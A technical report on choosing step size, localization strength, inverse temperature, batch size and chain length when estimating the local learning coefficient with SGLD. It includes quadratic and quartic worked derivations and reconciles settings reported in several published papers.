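# Choosing step size, localization strength and inverse temperature when estimating the local learning coefficient

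## What the estimator computes and which settings it needs

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate a neural network's loss is at a particular setting of its weights, meaning roughly how much room the weights have to move before the network does its task noticeably worse. It comes from singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe built for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter values give the same predictions. Researchers use the LLC to compare trained networks and to follow a single network through training. They can calculate it exactly only for a few special models, so for other models they estimate it with a random sampler, whose settings they have to choose.

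### The quantity

Write w for the full list of d weights. With n training examples (x_i, y_i), the training loss is

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w),

the average negative log-probability of the correct outputs. L(w), without the subscript, is the same average over unlimited data from the same source. Take a local minimum w* of L and a small ball around it, and let V(δ) be the volume of the weights in that ball whose loss is below L(w*) + δ. As the tolerance δ goes to zero, this volume shrinks according to

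V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ · (log 1/δ)^(q−1).

Here c is a constant and q is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is often 1, in which case the logarithm drops out. The exponent λ is the LLC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced the LLC and the estimator described below in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. They also interpreted λ in terms of information, as the number of extra bits of precision needed to specify the weights when the tolerance is halved close to the minimum.

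λ is easy to compute for a quadratic bowl. For L(w) = w₁² + w₂², the permitted region is a disc of radius √δ and area πδ, so λ = 1. With d such directions, the volume is proportional to δ^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Steepness does not change λ, because replacing w₁² with 100w₁² squeezes the disc into a thin ellipse whose area is still proportional to δ.

A quartic direction is flatter near its minimum than a quadratic one. The term w⁴ is below δ when |w| is below δ^(1/4), so the direction adds only 1/4 to the exponent. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. A lower LLC therefore means a more degenerate loss. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) gives the example w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, whose LLC is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, compared with 3/2 for three quadratic directions.

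### From a volume to an average loss

Measuring a volume directly in a million dimensions is hopeless. An online explainer, *learning coefficient estimation the details*, describes the way round this as a method of moments: construct a probability distribution in which the learning coefficient appears as a parameter, sample from it, compute an average and solve for the coefficient. For the LLC that distribution is the local posterior,

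p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favours weights with low loss. Its strength depends on the inverse temperature β and the number of examples n only through their product nβ, which is easiest to treat as a single number, an effective sample size. The second term acts like a spring that holds the sampler near w*, with stiffness set by the localization strength γ.

Why should an average loss reveal a volume exponent? Leave out the spring for a moment, treat L_n and L as equal, and take q = 1. By the volume law, the amount of weight space with excess loss between t and t + dt is proportional to t^(λ−1) dt, and the posterior multiplies this by e^(−nβt). The excess loss therefore follows a gamma distribution with shape λ and rate nβ, and the mean of that distribution is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the mean by nβ gives back λ. That is the estimator:

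λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)),

with E standing for the average over the local posterior.

Lau and colleagues derived the estimator less directly, from Watanabe's large-n formula for the free energy (the negative logarithm of the total posterior weight in a region). They also used this formula to set β = 1/log n. The derivation is weakest where it replaces a hard-edged ball with a spring. The free energy still has an expansion of the same form, but Lau and colleagues only conjecture that its coefficient equals the LLC, and they left the exact conditions on γ to future work. The theory therefore gives a value for β but not for γ.

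### One step and a whole run

The usual sampler is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed in 2011. One step is

w_(t+1) = w_t − (ε/2) [ nβ ∇L_m(w_t) + γ (w_t − w*) ] + N(0, ε).

L_m is the loss on a minibatch of m examples, and N(0, ε) is Gaussian noise of variance ε, drawn anew at each step for every weight. The bracket pulls the weights downhill and back towards w*, and the noise keeps them from settling. The drift is the bracket multiplied by half the step size ε, which is also the noise variance, so cutting ε to a quarter cuts the drift to a quarter but only halves the typical size of the noise. This pairing makes the chain approximately sample the local posterior when ε is small.

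A complete estimate then goes as follows.

1. Start the chain at w* and compute L_n(w*) once, over the whole dataset.
2. Draw a minibatch, compute its loss at the current weights, and record that loss.
3. Back-propagate the same loss to get the gradient, and take one SGLD step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the planned number of steps.
5. Discard the losses from the early steps (the burn-in), average the rest, subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.
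6. Run further chains from w* with different random seeds and average their estimates.

Step 2 saves most of the computation. The estimator needs L_n, the loss over all n examples, at every draw, which would mean a full pass through the data each time. Lau and colleagues instead reuse the minibatch loss already computed for the gradient. If the batch is freshly drawn, this loss is an unbiased estimate of L_n at the current weights, because those weights do not depend on the examples just drawn. (In practice they shuffle the dataset once and cut it into consecutive batches.) The minibatch loss is noisier than L_n, however. A single recorded loss can fall below L_n(w*) merely because that batch was easy, so individual values mean little and the estimate relies on their average.

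The paper's pseudocode averages the losses from every step, although the paper elsewhere recommends dropping the burn-in. Its last line divides by log n, which agrees with multiplying by nβ only if β is exactly 1/log n. Anyone who copies the pseudocode but picks a different nβ for the step has to change the last line as well.

### The list of settings

Most people run this procedure through *DevInterp*, a Python library from the research organisation Timaeus. The setting names below come from version 2.0 (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026).

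| Symbol | Setting | Role | Name in the library | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nβ | Inverse temperature times sample size | Weight of the loss in the local posterior; multiplier in the estimate | `n_beta` | Target |
| γ | Localization strength | Stiffness of the spring to w* | absent from the quick-start call | Target |
| ε | Step size | Noise variance per step; twice the drift factor | `lr` | Sampler |
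| m | Batch size | Examples per gradient | absent from the quick-start call | Sampler |
| C | Chains | Independent runs from w* | `num_chains` | Sampler |
| T | Draws | Recorded states per chain | `num_draws` | Sampler |
| B | Burn-in | Early steps thrown away | `num_burnin_steps` | Sampler |
| – | Thinning | Steps from one draw to the next | `num_steps_bw_draws` | Sampler |

The total length of a chain is `num_draws` × `num_steps_bw_draws` + `num_burnin_steps`. The quick-start example uses `lr=0.001`, `n_beta=30`, four chains and 200 draws. It doesn't set the localization strength γ, so a user who copies it gets the library's default. In *DevInterp* 1.2.0, van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) called the inverse temperature parameter `nbeta`, so scripts written for that version need `nbeta` changed to `n_beta`. They also warned there that LLC estimation was "more of an art than a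 science".

The last column of the table distinguishes target settings from sampler settings. The target settings, nβ and γ, define the distribution, so changing either one may change the estimate even with a perfect sampler. The sampler settings determine how faithfully the chain reproduces that distribution, and they would not affect the estimate if the sampler were perfect. Real samplers are imperfect, and *From Global to Local* (2025) reviews the convergence theory and concludes that the existing global guarantees for SGLD rest on assumptions that neural networks probably violate. A poor ε can therefore shift an estimate just as a different γ can, and the final number alone does not show which is responsible.

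The loss belongs with the target settings, although people rarely list it there, because multiplying it by a constant has the same effect as multiplying nβ by that constant. In the bracket-string experiments in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), the loss counts only the closing brackets but is divided by the number of all positions in the string. A string with few closing brackets therefore has a smaller loss, and the reported nβ of 1.77 has a weaker effect than it would if the loss were averaged over closing brackets alone.

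### Translating published settings

Papers rarely report these quantities in the same form. Hoogland and colleagues, who trained small transformers to do linear regression from examples in their input, reported ε and the products εβn/2 and εγ/2, which multiply the loss gradient and the displacement from w* in each step. Doubling each product and dividing by ε gives nβ and γ. With ε = 0.0003 and both products equal to 0.01, nβ and γ are both 0.02/0.0003, or about 67.

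The latest version of the paper lists nβ = 66.7, so that value applies, even though the paper's own calibration guide recommends m/log m, which is about 148 for a batch size m of 1,024. Recomputing an estimate from the recorded losses with the guide's value would give a figure 2.2 times too large.

The reported localization strength is less reliable. The latest version defines the scaled pull as εγ/4, where the earlier one had εγ/2. If the scaled pull is still 0.01, γ should now be 133, but the listed value is 13.3. The extra factor of two comes from the new version's update rule, which has γ/2 where the gradient of the local posterior requires γ. If the actual pull on the chains was 0.01 per step, then γ as defined in the local posterior was 67 under either notation. If 13.3 is right, the pull was five times weaker. A misplaced decimal point in 133 looks like the simplest explanation, but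 the printed numbers aren't enough to confirm it, so a reader reproducing the regression results should try both 13.3 and 67.

The settings for the two-layer language model in the same paper are easier to establish. The text and table appeared to disagree about γ, but the latest version states γ = 100 and nβ = 21.7. This nβ is 100/log 100, the value the guide's rule gives for a batch size of 100.

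Both versions also print the update with two signs reversed, adding the loss gradient and the displacement from w*, which the sampler must subtract. A chain that followed the printed update would climb the loss and move away from its starting point. With a factor of 0.01 per step, the reversed localization term alone would multiply any displacement by about twenty thousand in a thousand steps. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates, so the error is almost certainly in the typesetting and not in their code. The form given above, which agrees with that of Lau and colleagues, is the one to implement.

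Lau and colleagues first use γ for the radius of a ball around w*, then a page later for the strength of the spring. Increasing γ therefore allows more movement away from w* in the first case and less in the second. They also recommend checking the step size with an acceptance probability, a diagnostic from an older sampler that flags steps too large to follow the distribution. Their formula for it uses drift factor ε and noise variance 2ε, so its ε is half the SGLD step size. The formula also lacks the spring term and the minus sign that belongs in front of nβL_n.

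Elsewhere the symbols themselves move about:

- *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) writes the spring as a variance σ², so γ = 1/σ², and uses the letter γ for a parameter of its loss.
- *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists ε, γ and "n", but its n is the number of SGLD steps and its settings table has no nβ. Putting n = 500 into n/log n would give 80, a number with no bearing on the sampler.
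- *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which uses the same kind of sampler to measure the influence of single training examples, lists values of β from 10 to 10,000. These are presumably values of nβ. With its full batch of eight examples, the other reading would make nβ eight times larger.
- *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls the step size η and advises attention to "effective sample size", by which it means the number of effectively independent draws in a chain. That has nothing to do with nβ.

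Burn-in needs the same care, because including it in the average tends to lower the estimate. Each chain starts at w* with no excess loss, and the loss rises from there. The bracket experiments in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* have a nominal burn-in of 100 to 150 steps followed by 60 saved draws, but the reported statistic averages over all 160 to 210 updates.

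Putting the numbers in one notation allows the two drift factors to be compared. The table uses nβ = n/log n for Lau and colleagues, and the γ derived from the product of 0.01 for the regression transformers.

| Experiment | ε | nβ | γ | εnβ/2 | εγ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, linear networks of about 1,000 weights | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8,686 | 1 | 0.0022 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Lau and colleagues, linear networks of about 100 million weights | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 72,382 | 1 | 0.0007 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
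| Hoogland and colleagues, regression transformers | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 67 | 67 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, full model | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.77 | 0.1 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The column εnβ/2 is the closest to an ordinary learning rate, since it multiplies the plain loss gradient. Between the second and third rows, ε differs by a factor of 15,000, but this learning rate differs only by a factor of 14. Readers can therefore infer very little about how fast a chain moves downhill from its step size without knowing nβ. The last row is an outlier, with a learning rate that adds up to less than 0.001 over the 210 updates of a full-model chain. In all but very steep directions, nearly all the movement therefore comes from the injected noise, and the chain has little time to approach the local posterior distribution.

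These conversions hold only for plain SGLD. Some groups use a preconditioned version, which gives each weight its own step size based on its recent gradients, so the nominal ε no longer determines the drift. For example, the preferred settings in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* are ε = 0.001 and γ = 5,000, which give εγ/2 = 2.5. In plain SGLD, the pull toward w* would then move the weights past w* to 1.5 times their previous distance from it at every step.

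## What a simple quadratic loss predicts for each setting

When the loss is quadratic, every stage of the LLC estimate has an exact formula, so the effect of each setting can be calculated without running a sampler. The formulas for the sampler are standard, and recent papers derive most of them for SGLD in general. Their application to the LLC, including the worked example, was calculated for this report and has no known published source. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* lists as an open question how much bias a constant step size introduces into the estimate, and this calculation partly answers it.

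Let x_i be the displacement from w* along the i-th principal axis of the bowl, and h_i the curvature along that axis, so that

L_n(w) = L_n(w*) + ½ Σ h_i x_i².

The localization term and the injected noise are the same in every direction, so each axis is a separate one-dimensional problem.

The example has three weights, with curvatures 1 (steep), 0.01 (shallow) and 0 (flat), so its true LLC is ½ + ½ + 0 = 1.

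### Localization strength and inverse temperature

Along one axis the local posterior is proportional to exp(−½ a x²), where

a = nβh + γ

is the total stiffness, part of it from the loss and part from the spring. This is a Gaussian with variance 1/a, so the mean excess loss is h/(2a). Multiplying by nβ and adding up the axes gives the estimate that a perfect sampler would return:

λ_ideal = ½ Σ nβh_i / (nβh_i + γ).

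Each curved direction should contribute ½ to the estimate, but it contributes ½ times the fraction of its stiffness that comes from the loss rather than the localization term. A direction with curvature γ/(nβ) therefore contributes half of what it should, while much steeper directions contribute almost the full ½ and much shallower ones almost nothing. The estimate is always too low, by an amount that depends only on γ/(nβ) for a given loss.

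With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the steep direction contributes 0.495 and the shallow one 0.25, for an ideal estimate of 0.745. Raising γ to 100 reduces the estimate to 0.255, because the spring then supplies half the stiffness even in the steep direction. Raising nβ to 10,000 instead, while keeping γ = 1, increases the estimate to 0.995.

*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) discusses a sum of the same form, David MacKay's effective dimension Σ h_i/(h_i + s), where s is a positive constant. The effective dimension is never larger than the number of curved directions, and it is exactly twice the ideal estimate when s = γ/(nβ). *Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Gibbs-ERM Principle* (2019) bounds the excess loss of weights sampled near a minimum by a similar sum divided by the inverse temperature, plus correction terms.

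If nβ grows while γ stays fixed, every curved direction eventually counts in full. This fits the theory in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, where the localization strength affects how fast the estimate converges but not its limit. But convergence can be slow, since a direction with curvature 10⁻⁶ counts for half its full amount only once nβ is a million times γ. For a network whose curvatures range over many orders of magnitude, the ideal estimate is closer to half the number of directions with curvature above γ/(nβ) than to the exponent in the volume law.

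### Step size

With the full gradient, one SGLD step along an axis is

x_(t+1) = (1 − εa/2) x_t + N(0, ε).

Once the chain has settled, its variance v is the same before and after a step, so v = (1 − εa/2)² v + ε. Solving for v gives

v = 1 / (a (1 − εa/4)).

A finite step makes the chain's variance larger than the correct value, 1/a, which biases the estimate upward. The variance is 11% too large at εa = 0.4 and twice the correct value at εa = 2. At εa = 4 the multiplier 1 − εa/2 reaches −1, so each step moves the chain to the mirror image of its last position, plus new noise, and the variance grows without limit. Above 4 the chain diverges exponentially.

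In *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, Balsubramani (2026) derives the same variance and, after a change of notation, the same stability limit for a general Langevin sampler.

The table gives the long-run estimate for the example, using full gradients.

| nβ | γ | Ideal | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.914 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.255 | 0.256 | 0.507 |
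| 10,000 | 1 | 0.995 | 1.163 | diverges |

The 0.914 in the first row is closer to the truth than the ideal 0.745 only because two errors happen to partly cancel. The spring removes 0.25 from the shallow direction, while the large step adds 0.17 to the steep one. Tuning ε on this model until the estimate is correct would give about 0.0134, but there is no reason to use that value for a loss with a different mix of curvatures.

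Raising either nβ or γ increases a, so at a fixed ε it also increases the step-size error. In the second row, the larger γ lowers the ideal estimate, and ε = 0.01 then doubles that lower value. In the third row, the target is nearly unbiased, but sampling is stable only if ε is below 0.0004.

A chain can also be badly wrong without blowing up. At εa = 3 in its steepest direction, it stays finite indefinitely and counts that direction four times over. Lau and colleagues warn from experience that large steps cause overestimates or numerical overflow, and the formula puts both on one curve. (Their guide gives the remedy backwards, advising a larger step when the acceptance probability is too low. In the quadratic case numerical error grows with ε, so the step should be smaller.)

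Running at two step sizes helps separate the errors. At ε = 0.005 the first row gives 0.817. Doubling this and subtracting the 0.914 cancels the part of the bias proportional to ε and leaves 0.721, fairly close to the ideal 0.745. The extrapolation doesn't remove the bias from the spring, so the estimate remains below the true value of 1.

### Chain length, burn-in and number of chains

A chain's variance builds up from zero at w*. Iterating the update gives, after t steps,

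v_t = v [1 − (1 − εa/2)^(2t)] ≈ v (1 − e^(−εat)).

When εa is small, a direction settles over about 1/(εa) steps, and until then its contribution is too small. At nβ = 100, γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the steep direction settles almost at once, but the shallow one takes about 50 steps. Averaging the first 200 recorded losses, with no burn-in, gives 0.847 instead of 0.914. Discarding the first 200 steps and averaging the next 200 removes nearly all of that shortfall.

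Cutting ε to 0.0001 removes the step-size bias, but the shallow direction then needs 5,000 steps to settle. If the user doesn't lengthen the chain and still averages only the first 200 losses, the moderate overestimate becomes a severe underestimate of 0.287.

The required chain length depends on the spread of stiffnesses. If εa = 0.4 is acceptable in the stiffest direction, the softest direction that matters takes 2.5 × a_max/a_min steps to settle. In the example, a_max/a_min is about 50 with γ = 1 and only 2 with γ = 100. Strong localization adds the same stiffness to every direction, which makes sampling easy but also hides the shallow directions.

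A settled chain still gives a noisy estimate, because successive draws are correlated. Wang, Ding and Huggins (2026), in *Accurate Large-sample Uncertainty Quantification using Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, calculate how many steps of a chain are worth one independent draw of its position. In the present notation, this is 4/(εa) − 1 for the slowest direction, or 199 steps for the shallow direction at ε = 0.01. The loss depends on the square of the position, so its autocorrelation decays about twice as fast, and 200 draws contain roughly two independent readings of the loss. Four such chains would give a standard error of about 0.13 on a contribution of 0.25. More chains reduce this scatter but not any bias that all the chains share, including the bias from stopping too early.

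When the number of steps K is fixed, the step size ε trades bias against variance. *(Non-) asymptotic properties of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015) finds that the squared error is the sum of a bias term proportional to ε² and a variance term proportional to 1/(Kε). The best ε and the typical error it gives therefore both shrink as K^(−1/3), so reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps.

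### Batch size

A minibatch gradient equals the full gradient plus an error. If the gradient of a single example has variance σ² along the axis, the error for m independently drawn examples has variance σ²/m. The update multiplies this error by εnβ/2, which adds ε²(nβ)²σ²/(4m) to the variance of each step. The injected noise has variance ε, so the relative size of the extra noise is

r = ε(nβ)²σ² / (4m).

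If σ² is roughly constant near w*, the chain's variance is 1 + r times its full-gradient value. The bias is upward again.

When the loss is a negative log-probability and the model describes the data correctly, the variance of the single-example gradient at the optimum equals the curvature, so σ² = h is a plausible value. In the example with nβ = 100, γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a batch of 100 then gives r = 0.25 in the steep direction and almost zero in the shallow one. This raises the estimate from 0.914 to 1.08, and a batch of 25 raises it to 1.58.

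Under the same assumption, and with a weak spring, the minibatch bias is nβ/m times the step-size bias when both are small, so increasing the batch size beyond nβ brings little improvement. The m/log m rule in Hoogland and colleagues' calibration guide keeps nβ below m for any batch of three or more, but the n/log n rule can make nβ many times larger than m. At nβ = 8,686, for example, a batch of 500 would make the minibatch bias 17 times the step-size bias.

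Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler–Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error*, find the same two terms for much more general distributions. To first order in the step size, the bias of SGLD has one part from the curvature and one from the gradient noise, and larger batches reduce only the noise part. For a quadratic, their result gives an excess variance of ε/4 from the step plus r/a from the minibatches, which matches the formulas above.

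Their alternative sampler removes the curvature part without extra gradient evaluations. Each step uses the average of the current random vector and the previous one. On a quadratic with full gradients, this makes the variance exactly 1/a at any stable step size, so the 0.914 in the example would return to 0.745. In a logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Ye and colleagues estimated a smaller mean squared error for this sampler than for SGLD.

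Batch size also affects the noise in the recorded losses. If single-example losses have a standard deviation of 1, the loss on a batch of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1. Multiplying by nβ = 100 gives a standard deviation of 10 for an LLC estimate from a single batch, and averaging over 800 independent batches still leaves 0.35. This noise adds variance but no bias, and most of it cancels when a chain goes through the shuffled dataset a whole number of times.

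### The formulas applied to published settings

Three numbers summarise what the estimator can measure with given settings: the curvature at which a direction contributes half its full amount, γ/nβ; the settling time for a direction of curvature 1; and the largest curvature at which the chain stays stable, (4/ε − γ)/nβ. The table gives these numbers for the experiments of the previous section and for the reinforcement-learning agents in a further paper. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* used ε = 10⁻⁶, nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200 for those agents.

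| Experiment | Curvature counted at half | Steps to settle at h = 1 | Largest stable curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, about 1,000 weights | 0.0001 | 230 | 920 |
| Lau and colleagues, about 100 million weights | 0.00001 | 690 | 2,800 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression transformers | 1 | 25 | 200 |
| *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* | 0.2 | 830 | 4,000 |
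| *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, full model | 0.06 | 107,000 | 450,000 |

With the regression transformers' settings, chains settle quickly and well, but the estimate largely leaves out directions with curvature below 1. Lau and colleagues' settings define a target that includes directions with far lower curvature, but a direction of curvature 0.001 would need about 200,000 steps to settle in their smaller networks. In the last row, 210 updates are enough only for curvatures above roughly 540. Two estimates can therefore differ because they include different directions, even if each sampler performs well at its own settings.

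### Tests of the theory on constant-step samplers

Much of the older theory of stochastic-gradient samplers treats the chain as a continuous-time process, in which the step-size factor 1 − εa/4 disappears. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) relates the discrete and continuous descriptions for ordinary stochastic gradient descent near a minimum. A step-by-step covariance equation is exact for the linearised process, and the continuous formula is its limit for small steps.

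To test how much the difference matters, Wang and colleagues used each theory to choose a step-size matrix meant to give the samples a particular covariance, then measured how far the actual covariance was from that target. In a simulated linear regression with 50 parameters and 5,000 examples, the continuous theory had a relative error of 0.67 with batches of 16 and 0.98 with batches of 500. Their step-by-step theory had errors of 0.66 and 0.67 at those batch sizes. The continuous theory was less accurate with the larger batches because it gives larger step sizes for them.

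The step-by-step theory had no advantage when steps were small. In a Poisson regression with batches of 16, the two theories did equally well, and on the Boston housing data with the same batch size the continuous theory was better (0.25 against 0.34). Wang and colleagues also fitted a tiny neural network, with hidden layers of two and three units, to a diabetes dataset. All the theories they compared agreed at small learning rates, but only the step-by-step one stayed accurate as the rate grew. This is the nearest available check of the quadratic formulas on a neural network, but it differs from LLC estimation because these experiments injected no Langevin noise and had no spring.

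The same work corrects the minibatch formula, which assumes a constant σ². Examples differ in curvature as well as in gradient, so the gradient noise changes as the chain moves away from w*. The correction matters most for a network that fits every training example almost perfectly, because the single-example gradients vanish at w* and nearly all of the minibatch noise comes from the varying curvature.

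### A quartic direction

A quadratic bowl contains only the simplest kind of degenerate direction, a completely flat one. Consider instead the loss c·x⁴, whose true contribution is ¼. Its second derivative at w* is zero, so any method based on curvature at that point would count it as nothing. The LLC estimator does register it. Integration by parts shows that 4nβc·x⁴ + γx² averages exactly 1 over the local posterior, and therefore

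nβ E[c x⁴] = ¼ (1 − γ E[x²]).

Without localization, a direction with quartic loss cw⁴ contributes ¼ to the estimate at every nβ. Localization again makes the estimate too low, by a fraction of approximately 0.34γ/√(nβc) when it is weak. For c = 1 and nβ = 100, the contribution is 0.242 at γ = 1 and 0.023 at γ = 100. At γ = 100, the quartic direction therefore loses over 90% of its contribution, while the steep quadratic direction loses only half.

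The square root also makes raising nβ less effective in a quartic direction. Once the spring is weak, a hundredfold increase in nβ cuts the shortfall by a factor of about 100 in a quadratic direction but only about 10 in a quartic one. Strong localization can therefore blur the distinction between quadratic and quartic directions, which the LLC is supposed to capture.

On a quartic loss, the sampler takes on the order of 1/(ε√(nβc)) steps to spread out to its typical width. Its stability depends on where the chain is, because a quartic gets steeper further out. If we ignore the spring, a chain that strays beyond x² = 1/(εnβc) overshoots and lands further out than it started, and the next overshoot is worse. With ε = 0.01, nβ = 100 and c = 1, the threshold is x = 1 and the typical |x| is below 0.2, so the risk is negligible. With a larger step size, a chain could run normally for thousands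 of steps and then diverge after one unlucky draw.

### Why real networks may depart from the calculation

The formulas use the curvature at w*, but the chain may move to where that curvature no longer applies. This causes no error in the example, because the flat direction stays flat at any distance. A large network, however, may have a million nearly flat directions, each with variance 1/γ at equilibrium. The chain would then end up at a distance of about 1,000 from w* with γ = 1, or about 100 with γ = 100. Few directions of a real loss stay flat that far out. Short chains travel less, since the variance in a flat direction after t steps is only about εt, but then the estimate depends on when the chain stops.

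Trained networks also have directions in which the loss curves downward, so h is negative. The quadratic posterior then exists only if γ exceeds nβ|h|, and the direction contributes a negative amount to the estimate. With h = −0.01, nβ = 100 and γ = 2, the ideal contribution is −½. If γ is smaller than nβ|h|, the chain moves away exponentially until the shape of the loss changes. A slope at w* also lowers the estimate, because the chain can reach lower loss by moving downhill.

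Preconditioned SGLD changes the formulas again. They could easily include a fixed step size for each weight, but the usual method keeps adjusting the step sizes to recent gradients. Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain that this alters the distribution being sampled unless the update includes a correction term that takes a lot of computation. They also saw ordinary SGLD diverge on a three-layer network trained on MNIST when the step size, in their units, was between 0.45 and 0.55. Their method, which uses one step size for all weights and shrinks it where gradients are large, kept its performance at an average step size of 0.5. A stability limit set by the steepest region would produce this pattern, although they did not measure the curvatures needed to check it against εa = 4.

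## Choosing the inverse temperature: the 1/log n rule and departures from it

For a million training examples, the rule β = 1/log n gives nβ ≈ 72,000, but researchers who study transformers mostly use nβ between 10 and 150. Watanabe derived the rule for a related problem in Bayesian statistics, and his proof applies in the limit as n goes to infinity.

### Watanabe's theorem

Bayesian statisticians compare models by their free energy, but computing it usually requires sampling at many temperatures (1/β, where β is the inverse temperature). In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) looked for a single temperature at which the average loss equals the free energy.

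1. Define a free energy for every β: F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw, where φ is the prior density. The ordinary free energy is F(1), and F(0) = 0.
2. For large n, F(1) ≈ nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (q − 1) log log n, where w₀ minimises the population loss and q is the multiplicity. The term λ log n comes from the volume law: at β = 1 the posterior concentrates on weights with excess loss of order 1/n, and their volume shrinks like n^(−λ).
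3. The derivative of F(β) is the mean total loss, E[nL_n(w)], at that β. F(1) is therefore the average of this mean over all β from 0 to 1. The mean falls steadily as β rises, because its own derivative is minus a variance, so it equals F(1) at exactly one β.
4. When β is proportional to 1/log n, the mean total loss is nL_n(w₀) + λ/β plus smaller terms. This matches the first two terms of F(1) when λ/β = λ log n, which gives β = 1/log n.

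So β = 1/log n has a special role in estimating the free energy. Subtracting nL_n(w₀) from the mean in step 4 and multiplying by β gives an estimate of λ alone, and its leading term is λ for any β = β₀/log n with constant β₀ > 0. This is the LLC estimator without the localization term, and it approaches λ as n grows.

The theorem has a technical condition that can fail when a model is singular and cannot represent its data source exactly. A language model trained on web text presumably has both properties.

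### Small β, large nβ

The smaller terms show what the estimator needs. After multiplication by β, the result in step 4 becomes

λ̂ = λ + U √(λβ/2) + terms of order β.

U is a random number with mean zero that depends on which examples are in the training set. If the model can represent the data source, the variance of U is below 1. With λ = 100 and a million examples, the random error then has a standard deviation of at most 1.9 under the 1/log n rule, compared with about 7 at β = 1. For some models, including all regular ones, U is zero.

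Imai (2019) calculated in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* that the next term lowers the estimate by βν(β) on average. The singular fluctuation ν measures how much the log-probabilities of single examples vary over the posterior. In Imai's simplest case, estimating the mean of a normal distribution, λ and ν are both ½, so at β = 1 they cancel and the estimate averages zero.

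That calculation measures the loss from w₀, which is unknown in practice. Measuring it from the minimum of the training loss removes the bias in regular models. Watanabe warns that in singular models the gap in nL_n between w₀ and the minimum is much larger, so the substitution can make the estimate too high. Either way, the error is proportional to β.

Sampling hotter than 1/log n therefore reduces the errors that come from having a finite training set. At nβ = 30 with a million examples, β is 0.00003 and these errors hardly matter. But the mean excess loss of the sampled weights is λ/(nβ), and the volume law becomes exact only as the excess loss goes to zero. The estimator therefore needs both a small β and a large nβ. Setting β = 1/log n provides both as n goes to infinity, but the theorem doesn't show that it is the best compromise at any particular n.

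### The multiplicity correction and regression over temperatures

Watanabe's proof also gives the leading correction when nβ is finite. Relative to the minimum loss, the total posterior weight is proportional to (log nβ)^(q−1)/(nβ)^λ. Taking the negative logarithm, differentiating with respect to β and multiplying by β gives

λ̂ ≈ λ − (q − 1)/log(nβ).

The correction is zero for q = 1. For q = 2, it is 0.29 at nβ = 30, 0.20 at nβ = 148 and 0.09 at nβ = 72,000. These values are trivial next to an estimate of 100, but the correction could matter if q is large, and q is unknown for trained transformers.

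Given this formula, one could remove the error by estimating the LLC at several temperatures, regressing the estimates on 1/log(nβ), and taking the intercept as λ. The loss w₁²w₂², with both weights confined to the range −1 to 1, is a convenient test because λ = ½ and q = 2. A perfect sampler with no localization term would return 0.314 at nβ = 30 and 0.387 at nβ = 1,000. The line through these two points has an intercept of 0.459, which is closer to ½ than either estimate. Its slope implies a multiplicity of 1.5 rather than 2, so higher-order terms still matter at these temperatures.

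With a spring, the regression can make the estimate of λ worse. In the three-weight quadratic example from the previous section, where λ = 1 and q = 1, the ideal estimates at γ = 1 are 0.745 at nβ = 100 and 0.995 at nβ = 10,000. Regressing these on 1/log(nβ) gives an intercept of 1.245 and an apparent multiplicity above 3, because the slope is read as multiplicity but here reflects the spring's weakening influence as nβ grows. Raising γ in proportion to nβ would hold the spring's bias constant in quadratic directions but increase it in quartic ones, where it depends on γ/√(nβ). The regression is safe only when the spring has a negligible effect at every temperature used.

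A related family of methods uses the slope of the mean loss. Watanabe showed that the difference in mean total loss between two inverse temperatures, divided by the difference in 1/β, also converges to λ. This estimator doesn't need the loss at w*. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* presents this estimator and a later one by Imai as two applications of the same expansion.

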